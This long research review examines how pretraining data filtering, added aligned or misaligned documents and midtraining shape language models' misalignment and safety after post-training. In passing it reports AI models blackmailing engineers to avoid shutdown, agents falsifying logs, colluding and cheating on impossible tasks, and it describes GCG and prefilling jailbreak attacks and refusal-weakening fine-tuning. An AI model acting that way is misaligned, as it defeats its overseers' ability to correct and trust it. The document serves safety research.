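In one question on psychopathy, a person asks an AI whether it is okay to destroy someone's business as payback. Answers that suggest a hacking attack or damaging rumours score high, while those that suggest a calm conversation or better service at the person's own business score low.

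Filtering out writing about AI had lowered the model's misalignment rate, but on this test the filtered model scored higher than the "Unfiltered" one on the negative traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The team attributes the higher scores to the filtered model's poor understanding of how an "AI system" should behave, which pushed its answers closer to random. Since the "Unfiltered" model scored below 50% on these traits, random answers would raise the scores and make the model's personality look worse.

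The filtered model also stayed consistently closer to chance on the other half of the test, which measured the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). This supports the explanation that it had learned little about what AI systems are like, which might move its scores towards the middle on every trait. There is no obvious reason why becoming more malicious would do the same to its extraversion score.

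On both sets of misalignment questions, the filtered model's score moved away from 50%, so random answers can't explain the apparent improvement there. The model might have learned little about an AI's personality and still be able to pick the responsible action out of two. The two tests also differ, because the misalignment questions often describe what the developers want, while the answer to a question about revenge on a business rival depends more on what the model predicts an AI would say.

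The team also calls the filtered model's Big Five scores a sign of a "neutral prior", which differs slightly from poor understanding. A model can understand a question and still have no expectation about how an AI would answer it. An experimenter could distinguish the two by asking the same questions about a human character. If the filtered model's answers also clustered near 50% there, the cause would probably be poor understanding of the questions.

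The personality tests also have a floor. After post-training, the "Unfiltered" model with aligned documents after midtraining had psychopathy scores near zero under every prompt, so filtering its corpus could not have measurably lowered them.

### A possible floor in FineWeb-Edu

It is unclear whether anyone has run the removal experiment on FineWeb-Edu instead of DCLM, and the result would be hard to interpret without a count of the AI discourse in FineWeb-Edu.

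If the topic filter flagged 1% of FineWeb-Edu instead of 9.30%, it would remove 5 billion tokens from a 500-billion-token run instead of 46.5 billion. If the effect were proportional to the amount removed, the 13.8-point fall on DCLM's article questions would shrink to about 1.5 points, which is no larger than the usual standard error from prompt wording alone. The experiment would probably show no effect, even if writing about AI had the same influence per token in both corpora.

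Proportionality is only a convenient assumption. The documents added after midtraining had large effects despite their small dose, but they were dense, closely matched the test and came at the end of training. A few web pages about AI spread across pretraining would probably have far less effect.

A null result on FineWeb-Edu could easily mislead. In a hypothetical experiment, the misalignment rate is 45% for a model trained on text without a quality filter, 32% for one trained on FineWeb-Edu, and 31% for one trained on FineWeb-Edu with the remaining AI discourse removed. A researcher who trained only the last two models would conclude that writing about AI hardly matters, because the quality filter had already removed most of the harmful writing, along with much else. The one-point difference would be accurate for FineWeb-Edu but would not show the effect of removing AI discourse from unfiltered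 text.

FineWeb-Edu may also contain plenty of flagged text but little writing about misbehaving AI. The topic filter removes any document that contains "transformer", so it would probably discard school physics lessons about electrical transformers, which FineWeb-Edu's classifier is likely to favour. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers even in DCLM. If most of FineWeb-Edu's flagged pages were lessons of this kind, the filter could remove 10% of the corpus and barely change the amount of writing about misbehaving AI. An experimenter would need to count that writing separately, because a large flagged share could include very little of it.

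The FineWeb-Edu control could also score close to 50% because its shortage of everyday social writing made the scenarios harder to follow. The model would then be guessing more often, which would shrink whatever small effect the removal had.

Adding misaligned documents to the FineWeb-Edu control after midtraining would test for this with only a billion extra tokens. If the misalignment rate rose to around 70%, that would show that the test can detect a change and that the model can follow the questions. A null result from the removal would then mean either that the corpus had little relevant writing to remove or that the writing had little influence, and only a count of the relevant pages could help decide between the two.

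## How a cleaner baseline changes the effect of later safety training

Developers care more about a model's behaviour after post-training than before it, and the model that behaves best before post-training may not behave best afterwards. Several teams have argued that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour before later training can teach it to avoid that behaviour. If they are right, a model trained on a very clean baseline may look safe at first but respond poorly to safety training, because it has learned little about the behaviour it is being trained to avoid.

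Let r₀ be a model's rate of bad behaviour before safety training and r₁ its rate afterwards. A model from a dirtier corpus usually starts with a higher r₀, and safety training may lower its rate by more points for that reason alone. The exposure idea makes the stronger prediction that this model also finishes with a lower r₁ than the model from the clean corpus.

The idea has a precedent in work on toxic language, such as insults and hate speech. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues had found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity. It also lowered their scores in most areas of question answering. (Li and Chen's team is not the one that built DCLM.)

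### Adding 4chan posts to C4

Li, Chen and colleagues started from an account of how networks store concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. If it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and suppressing one concept then disturbs others. For a concept i with direction vᵢ (a vector of length 1), the team defined entanglement as

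Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

which is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. They trained tiny transformers with four internal dimensions on twelve artificial features and varied how much data some of the features had. Common features had an entanglement of about 0.8, and the rare ones came down towards that level as their data increased. If toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, its direction may likewise be badly entangled, and suppressing it later could damage unrelated abilities.

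The team then trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a mix of C4, a filtered web corpus, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Across runs, the 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five points while the amount of C4 stayed the same, so the training data grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. Each run took at most 12 hours on 16 H100s, so the team could train two models per mixture with different random seeds.

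Adding a moderate amount of 4chan data raised MMLU scores, though the extra tokens may account for some of that. The ability to recognise toxic text rose with each increase in 4chan data. To see where this ability came from, the team compared the 0% and 25% models using probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained here to detect toxic text from the activations of a single attention head. The probes used 8,960 texts labelled by people. Their average accuracy was only slightly higher in the 25% model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18 points), but that model had more heads with very high accuracy, which are the heads that matter for steering.

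Steering, or inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of chosen attention heads away from a concept while the model is writing. The team steered the 30 best heads at three strengths, and also tested a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, scored the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts each from Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model.

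| Treatment | Toxigen: C4 only | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: C4 only | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
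| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model on both collections. With any of the six treatments, it was less toxic, a reversal that the exposure idea predicts.

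The steering rows overstate the advantage somewhat, because the same steering strength damaged the 4chan model more. With medium steering, the 4chan model had about the same loss as the C4 model with strong steering (2.85 against 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Preference training gives a cleaner comparison because the losses were nearly equal, and there the 4chan model was ahead by 11 and 17 points.

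The team also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the C4 model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

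### Why the result depends on how clean C4 is

With steering, toxicity fell as 4chan's share of the corpus rose to about 10%. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below the C4 model's level. The team calls 10% the best share for models and corpora of this size and advises developers to find the best share for their own.

That percentage counts only the added posts, which assumes that C4 itself has almost no toxic text. Li, Chen and colleagues chose C4 because its builders had filtered out low-quality and toxic pages, and they describe it as completely clean in one place and almost pure in another. C4's filter relies on a list of forbidden words, so it could miss hostile writing that uses ordinary ones. The C4 model's training data seems to have included some toxic text, since about 6 of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the model's toxicity direction were toxic, against about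 11 for the model trained with 25% 4chan data.

If 5% of C4 were toxic, the "10%" mixture would contain 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5% toxic text. A developer who added 10% to a corpus with no toxic text would then fall short of the best dose, and one whose corpus already contained 15% would gain nothing by adding more. The experiment therefore supports adding toxic text to a corpus as clean as C4, but it is much weaker evidence about corpora cleaned with other filters. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM may contain a different share of toxic text than C4.

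### Filtering and rewriting a FineWeb-Edu mixture

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on FineWeb-Edu in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of FineWeb-Edu, programming questions, mathematics and machine-written textbooks. Two classifiers rated the safety of each document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team kept the higher rating.

It then changed the corpus in steps, first keeping only documents rated 0 and then adding rewritten versions of those rated 1 to 3. Next, it used documents rated 4 or 5 to create dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Finally, it turned such dialogues into "moral education" articles explaining why the request was wrong. The rewritten documents kept their subject but changed the framing. For example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in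 which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows.

All the models then had the same chat fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards they all refused nearly every direct harmful request, so a floor effect hid any differences between them. The team therefore briefly trained them further on school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with.

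| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 38.8% |
| Documents rated 0 only | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model five points worse. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that never sees unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Another possible cause is that the filter removed useful text, since its classifiers were tuned to miss as little harmful text as possible and often flagged harmless pages. But general ability doesn't seem to have suffered. The average over nine capability tests was 42.8% for the ordinary mixture and 42.7% for the safest text.

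The FineWeb-Edu pages in the "ordinary" mixture had already passed a quality filter, so the five-point penalty is the effect of filtering a selected corpus further. The same safety filter would remove more text from a dirtier baseline. That could increase the penalty, or turn it into a gain if the baseline contained more bad text than the model needed.

Adding text that both described harm and judged it produced the larger gains. Rewritten documents lowered the rate by 10.2 points from the safe-only model, about twice as much as the safe-only filter had raised it. Li, Chen and colleagues had added abuse with no commentary, and their study supports a version of the exposure idea in which raw examples help by sharpening the model's concept of toxicity. The rewriting study supports a version in which raw examples are better than none and examples with an explanation are better still.

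### When the safety data arrives

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the same group (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) later tested when in pretraining this material should appear. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens of a similar FineWeb-Edu mixture. Each model began on safe text only, and the rewritten documents and refusals were added after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never.

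With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four even before post-training. This contradicts the part of the exposure idea that predicts the cleanest model will look safe at first. The difference from the toxicity study may come from the test, which gives a base model the opening of a harmful text and checks whether the model completes it. A model trained without examples of refusing is unlikely to stop.

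The base models that received the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and the ranking was similar after chat fine-tuning. After the extra mathematics training, starting the safety data at 20% worked best. One suggested explanation is that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language.

The ranking changed when the team used SafeBeam, a text generation method that relies on warning tags inserted into harmful pretraining documents. At each step, it discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a warning tag. With SafeBeam, the models that started earliest were the safest at all three stages, presumably because they had longer to learn what the tag meant. Under GCG attacks, though, SafeBeam worked better in the models that started at 20% or 60%.

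These comparisons change timing and dose together, because a model that starts at 0% trains on the safety mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% trains on it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently give safer models, which suggests that timing matters too. Also, none of the four models trained on the ordinary mixture with its harmful documents unchanged. The experiment can show that safe-only text is worse than safe text plus lessons about harm, but not whether the model benefited from learning about harm or from practising refusals.

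### Safety reflections and matching post-training

Li, Tang and colleagues (*Beyond Safe Data*, June 2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, inserting a short "safety reflection" after every passage of up to about 100 words. Each reflection gave a small classifier's verdict, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category, and the document ended after an unsafe verdict. During fine-tuning, they added the same kind of verdict to the assistant's answers so that the model would check itself as it wrote and stop if an answer became harmful.

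The team also tried using the reflections at only one stage. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with under GCG attacks on two sets of requests, and under a "prefilling" attack, in which the attacker writes the first few characters of a compliant answer.

| Reflections added in | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests | GCG, AdvBench requests | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
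| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the reflections in pretraining did not help and made one attack much more successful. With matching fine-tuning, they lowered the success of all three attacks. On AdvBench, adding reflections to pretraining raised the attack success rate by 24.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning and lowered it by 5.9 points with matching fine-tuning. Because the effect changes direction, the interaction is not an artifact of the scale used to measure attack success.

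The effect of safety reflections also depends on the baseline corpus. FineWeb-Edu still contains some unsafe passages, so the model saw both "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. If the corpus had no unsafe passages, every verdict would be "safe", and the model could learn to write that word regardless of the passage. A safety filter and safety reflections might therefore each help when used alone on FineWeb-Edu but work badly together.

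After Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their finished model on harmful instructions and answers, it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, as did an ordinary FineWeb-Edu model. Even with SafeBeam, it complied with more than 60%. The reflection model complied with only 7% in a setup where the company controls the fine-tuning, mixes in a few of its own examples and starts each answer with a reflection. Without those protections, its rate rose to 79.5%.

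### Evidence against the exposure idea

The same paper contains the clearest case in which the cleanest corpus produced the safest model. Li, Tang and colleagues trained small models on about 2.5 billion tokens describing an artificial world of drugs and outcomes, so that they could control exactly what each model had seen. Statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" count as acceptable, because a patient may need to know about side effects. Statements that start from heart failure and name a drug that would cause it count as harmful, because they tell someone how to hurt another person.

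With only the harmful statements removed, the model still inferred them from the acceptable ones, and 30.6% of prefilling attacks succeeded. Rewriting the harmful statements with a warning instead of removing them led to a higher success rate of 43.0%. Removing every statement with a dangerous outcome brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Rewriting worked better than removal in the FineWeb-Edu experiment by Maini and colleagues but worse in the artificial world, probably because the harm there is a specific fact. A rewritten statement still links the drug to heart failure, while removing the statement keeps the model from learning the link and so from revealing it. Tice and colleagues defend exposing models to accounts of misaligned AI, but they similarly accept that filtering can keep a model ignorant of targeted technical subjects.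 The argument for exposure is more plausible for behaviour that needs no rare knowledge, such as abuse or lying.

The post-training results of Tice and colleagues on dispositions are mixed. The model that received misaligned documents throughout training ended with a lower misalignment rate than the "Unfiltered" control on both the textbook questions (19.0% against 29.2%) and the article questions, which is the reversal the exposure idea predicts. But models that received such documents only late in training ended above the control, so exposure alone was not enough. Either dose or timing could explain the difference.

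The topic-filtered model is also a problem for the idea. Post-training hardly changed its score, as expected from a lack of exposure, but the model still finished ahead of the control because it had started so far ahead.

Neither result is a strong test, because the team's post-training examples hardly addressed the behaviour it measured. Maini and colleagues used two of the same collections, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, but they measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, which those examples do address. A fair test would train each model on examples of the disposition being measured and check whether the model pretrained on the cleaner corpus learned less from them.

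### How post-training reorders interventions

When post-training can reverse the ranking of two models, the baseline affects which intervention looks best. The toxicity results give a rough illustration. In the mixtures with up to 20% 4chan, less toxic text always gave a less toxic base model, so an experimenter who tested only base models would recommend a filter that removes ten percentage points of toxic text.

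After preference training, the effect of filtering depends on the starting point. Going from 20% to 10% helps, lowering the Toxigen score from 29.3 to 27.5, but going from 10% to 0% does considerable harm, raising it to 38.9. Scores on Real Toxicity Prompts show the same pattern, falling from 16.0 to 13.0 and then rising to 29.7.

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM may differ in a similar way. FineWeb-Edu's classifier discards far more forum and comment text than DCLM's, and much hostile writing probably occurs in such text. If hostile writing is already scarce in FineWeb-Edu, removing more of it is more likely to weaken later safety training there than in DCLM, and adding explained examples of bad behaviour is more likely to help. An experiment on FineWeb-Edu could then find that adding such examples works better than removing hostile text, while the same experiment on DCLM finds little difference. This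 is a guess, because none of these studies trained the same set of models on both corpora.

The kind of post-training matters as much as the baseline. The 10% 4chan model was only 1.7 points less toxic than the C4 model on Toxigen after supervised fine-tuning, but the gap was 11.4 points after preference training.

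## Whether results carry over to commercial mixtures

On DCLM, aligned documents cut a small model's misalignment rate from 44.7% to 9.2%. Their effect in a company's production model would depend partly on how its pretraining text differs from DCLM, and most companies publish little about that text.

### What developers disclose

One detailed account is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters) with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion for any one token. Reflection AI pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as Tice and colleagues used for pretraining and midtraining together.

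| Data | Unique tokens (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.5 | 8.3 | 35.0% |
| Other languages, web | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.0% |
| Code | 3.6 | 8.4 | 35.5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.7 | 5.7 | 23.9% |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7% |

General English web text makes up only about a third of this mixture, whereas DCLM text made up about 95% of the control's training data in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Nearly 60% of Beam's tokens are code or technical material, much of it from PDFs that the company converted to text. The training run also repeated its better sources, going through the code more than twice on average.

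People often assume that commercial mixtures are less filtered than FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, and Beam supports this for quality filtering. The company removed near-duplicates from its web pages, then applied rules followed by classifiers, which together kept 18.5% of the deduplicated tokens, not counting pages in other languages. The nearest comparison for DCLM comes from a small sample of its source pool, in which its English filter kept 28.2% of the tokens and its whole pipeline kept 2.1%, which is about 7% of the English text. Beam's filters therefore kept roughly two and a half times as large a share. The comparison is rough because the pipelines started from different crawls and handled duplicates differently.

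Reflection AI also tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers and decided to train its own. It compared them by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a good page above a bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On a small set of difficult pages chosen by hand, including some well-written pages on taboo subjects, DCLM's classifier scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's 0.52 and the company's own 0.91. The company's classifier also did far better on a random sample of the web, but the reference labels for that sample came from the same language model that had labelled its training data. The stronger evidence is that, in a training comparison, ranking pages with DCLM's classifier required about 1.35 times as much computation as ranking them with the company's own to reach the same loss on general web text. Beam's mixture could therefore easily include pages that DCLM or FineWeb-Edu rejects, and exclude pages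 that they keep.

Reflection AI filtered harmful content and personal information out of Beam's pretraining text, while DCLM's developers left toxicity filtering to future work.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a narrower filter in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the accuracy above chance. Scores on ordinary tests did not fall significantly. The team drew the filtered set from a larger initial pool, so both models saw the same number of examples without repetition.

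Chen and colleagues present this as an experiment and do not say that Anthropic's production models use the filter. They suggest extending the method to misalignment by removing research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage by AI systems, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. If a company did this, its ordinary mixture would already have been through something like the topic filter that Tice and colleagues applied to DCLM, so a second topic filter would have less to remove.

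Crawl dates are harder to establish, but commercial mixtures almost certainly include newer text than DCLM, which stops at the end of 2022. In 2025 Anthropic published a study in which AI models blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on reducing this behaviour. It used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic had pretrained both before publishing the study, so their pretraining data could not have included accounts of the test. This precaution makes sense only if later pretraining data might contain recent articles about AI misbehaviour. Newer mixtures can also include accounts of real assistants and text written by them, which DCLM mostly lacks.

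### Whether large models need the filter

Li et al. and Penedo et al. chose their cut-offs by training small models on limited budgets. Filtering helps there because a model trained on only a small part of the web does better if that part is the best. It is less clear that filtering helps a company that can afford to train on almost all of the web.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this by asking how good a model each corpus could produce if computation were free. For a corpus D, they defined

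L*(D) = the minimum, over model size M and training tokens N, of loss(D, M, N),

where the loss measures how badly the trained model predicts held-out text. Since nobody can compute this for the whole web, they took a random 670-million-token sample of DCLM's unfiltered source pool and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on each version, repeating the data many times. The loosest filter required a page to contain at least two occurrences of very common English words, such as "the" and "of", and kept 50.4% of the tokens. The strictest was the full DCLM pipeline.

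The small models did best on filtered text throughout training. In models with about 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions, and it did so sooner in larger models. The team measured loss on three collections of fairly clean text, one of which was FineWeb-Edu itself. It suggests that a large enough model can learn from poor pages without letting them interfere with what it learns from good ones. Even pages with their words in random order helped, because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared near each other.

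As the pool of unfiltered text grew, a billion-parameter model needed more passes through it to beat the RefinedWeb rules. It needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full web pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ floating-point operations of training computation. They put today's largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

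They approximate the computation in a run as 6 × M × N. By that formula, the 6.9-billion-parameter models on DCLM took about 2.3 × 10²² operations and Beam took about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Beam used about 150 times as much computation as the disposition experiment, and the predicted crossover would take about 300,000 times as much as Beam. The extrapolation covers more than four orders of magnitude in pool size. The team's models are also dense, whereas Beam activates only some of its parameters for each token. The paper warns that such models may need more careful data selection.

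These results suggest that the best filter becomes looser as training runs grow, not that companies are about to give up filtering. Reflection AI found the same when developing Beam. It divided its English web pages by quality into twenty tiers with equal numbers of tokens. The smallest test models did best with only the top three tiers (15% of the text), and the largest did best with the top six (30%). Because the final model would be larger still, the company kept nine tiers.

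Large developers also have reason to loosen the filter because they need more text. DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are more than seven times what a 500-billion-token experiment needs, but less than half the amount of English web text on which Beam trained. Experimenters with small models therefore have more reason to prefer a heavily filtered baseline than a company training a large model does.

None of this shows how filtering affects dispositions, because Mohri and colleagues measured mainly loss and, to a lesser extent, scores on ordinary capability tests. Their explanation for why junk is harmless also may not apply to writing about AI. They expect a model to go wrong when its training data contains wrong answers to the questions it will face, such as many pages stating that Copenhagen is the capital of France, and a quick check found few pages that contradicted textbook facts. But there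 is no textbook answer to what an AI system does when someone threatens to switch it off. If most of the web's answers come from stories in which the machine lies, a larger model may learn that pattern better.

### The same documents in a larger run

The main experiment by Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of documents to 500 billion tokens of pretraining text, or 1%. The same 5 billion tokens would be 0.05% of an illustrative 10-trillion-token mixture and 0.02% of Beam's. To keep the share at 1%, a developer could generate 100 billion tokens for the 10-trillion-token run, at about $50,000, or 238 billion for Beam, at about $119,000. These costs assume roughly $500 per billion tokens, the rate implied by the DCLM experiment. Beam's pretraining took up to about four million GPU-hours, so the documents would add little to its total cost.

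Variety is a bigger obstacle. The aligned set had about two million tokens for each of the 2,671 article scenarios. At 100 billion tokens, each scenario would need about 37 million, or some 50,000 short documents about the same decision. The developer would have to invent many more scenarios or repeat the existing documents about twenty times. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating data became less useful after about four passes.

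Whether a developer should bother depends on whether the number of tokens or their share produces the effect. If the number matters, 5 billion tokens would work as well in a 10-trillion-token run as in a small one. If the share matters, the effect might almost vanish. The same uncertainty applies to the AI discourse already in the corpus. Suppose that 9.30% of Beam's English web text would trigger the topic filter, as in DCLM, and that nothing else in the mixture would. The flagged share would then be only 3.3% of the whole, about a third of DCLM's, but it would amount to 775 billion tokens, 17 times what the filter removed from the DCLM run. (The real share could be higher, since technical pages often contain flagged words such as "transformer".)

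No experiment appears to have varied the number of documents and their share of the training data separately while spreading them through pretraining. Experiments that add documents late give some indirect evidence. In the DCLM study, adding the small dose after midtraining lowered the base model's misalignment rate further than spreading eleven times as many tokens throughout pretraining did. The total share therefore can't determine the effect of late documents, and their concentration at the end may matter more.

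Baines and colleagues held that concentration constant by mixing their documents one to one with ordinary pretraining text, and varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. Larger doses generally strengthened the motivation that the documents described, but only weakly. A model with 4 billion parameters showed no effect at any dose tested, up to 50 million tokens, while models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters showed one. At a fixed concentration, model size can therefore matter more than the number of tokens.

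At commercial scale, adding documents late is also much cheaper and easier to undo than adding them throughout. This may be why the 2026 studies on larger models all added them late, so they provide little evidence about what the same documents would do if a company mixed them into trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

### OpenAI's test

In March 2026, OpenAI published the closest thing to a direct test of the DCLM result on a commercial mixture. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. It had already gone through standard pretraining on the company's own text. They continued training one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same amount of the misaligned documents. They mixed in no other text. A third copy, the control, skipped this step.

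All three copies then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it might have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on tests of science and competitive programming, and each reasoned before answering the questions about its behaviour.

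On the original two-option questions, the model trained with aligned documents scored best, the control second and the model trained with misaligned documents worst, as expected. All three were much better aligned than the small DCLM models. The gaps between the three were also smaller than those between the small models, perhaps partly because high scores leave less room for improvement. The gaps shrank further on the textbook questions, which are slightly less like the documents.

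The order disappeared on seven tests in a chat setting. These included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone who is about to replace it. The models trained with aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the tests. The model trained with aligned documents did better on the blackmail scenario, and the one trained with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

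Both models scored at least as well as the control on all seven chat tests. The researchers suggest that reading about AI alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whatever the AI in the documents did. But the control had no extra training, so the benefit could also come from the documents' style or from the additional training. A fourth copy trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would have helped separate these explanations.

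In the third group of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tests measured covert rule-breaking, such as falsifying logs or colluding with another agent. Others used impossible programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The model trained with aligned documents scored best on two tests and worst on another. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

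OpenAI concludes that this kind of midtraining did not meaningfully improve the model's alignment, and calls the results early and negative. The researchers suggest as possible reasons that the dose may have been too small, that documents added during pretraining might have a more lasting effect, and that other kinds of documents might generalise further. They also warn that the documents could teach a model to recognise tests, which would raise its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

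The OpenAI team's test weakens the case for using these particular documents late in a commercial model's training. It is weaker evidence about the DCLM result, because some of the effects that best survived post-training in that study came from documents present throughout pretraining, which the OpenAI team did not try. The DCLM study also had no chat or agent tests of this kind, and its small models might have failed them too.

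### Other midtraining studies of 2026

Anthropic reported a better outcome two months later. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on machine-written documents about the company's constitution, which describes the values and character it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AI systems that follow it. Training on a large set of both reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A smaller experiment with 14 million tokens of stories alone also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail or situations like those in the tests. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

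Anthropic's result agrees with OpenAI's on blackmail, the one scenario they nearly share, although the two otherwise appear to conflict. Blackmail was also the chat test on which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly beat the misaligned ones. The companies used different text and different post-training. Anthropic's documents explain the reasons for good conduct at length and describe a specific character, Claude, that later training reinforces. OpenAI's documents describe many unrelated AI systems, and the company's later training rewarded only correct answers. Either difference could explain why only one effect spread. Both companies tested their own models, and outsiders can't repeat either experiment.

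*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) and *Constitutional midtraining* (2026) used similar documents. According to the review by Baines and colleagues, the first found that documents about a model's specification, the rules its developer wants it to follow, can shape how the model generalises from later alignment training. The second found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure or when later fine-tuning conflicted with the documents.

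Experiments by Baines and colleagues suggest why the effect might not survive commercial post-training. A few conflicting examples could undo the effect of the documents about the shipping charter. The researchers also tried replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks in which the charter and profit never conflict. The documents raised the rate at which the model followed the charter by 34% with fine-tuning, but by only 8% with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the most profitable option.

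The documents also gave limited help with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. The team omitted two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew from the fine-tuning examples but covered them in the documents. The documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without giving worked examples. Commercial post-training cannot demonstrate every situation that a model will meet, and developers would most want the documents to help in the situations it leaves out.

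Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, also found that the effect wore off, in a much smaller study. They chose compassion for animals because ordinary safety training mostly ignores it, which would make the effect of their documents easier to see. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents in which AI systems and respected institutions treat animal welfare as part of good decision-making. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animals, against 40% for one trained on question-and-answer examples with similar content. The advantage disappeared after another 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction data.

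The comparison is less clear than the scores suggest, because the first model trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second on only 0.19 million. This training also came after Meta had turned the model into an assistant, so it was not midtraining in the usual sense. Still, the result shows how small an effective late dose can be, since 5 million tokens is less than a millionth of the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta trained the previous version of this model.

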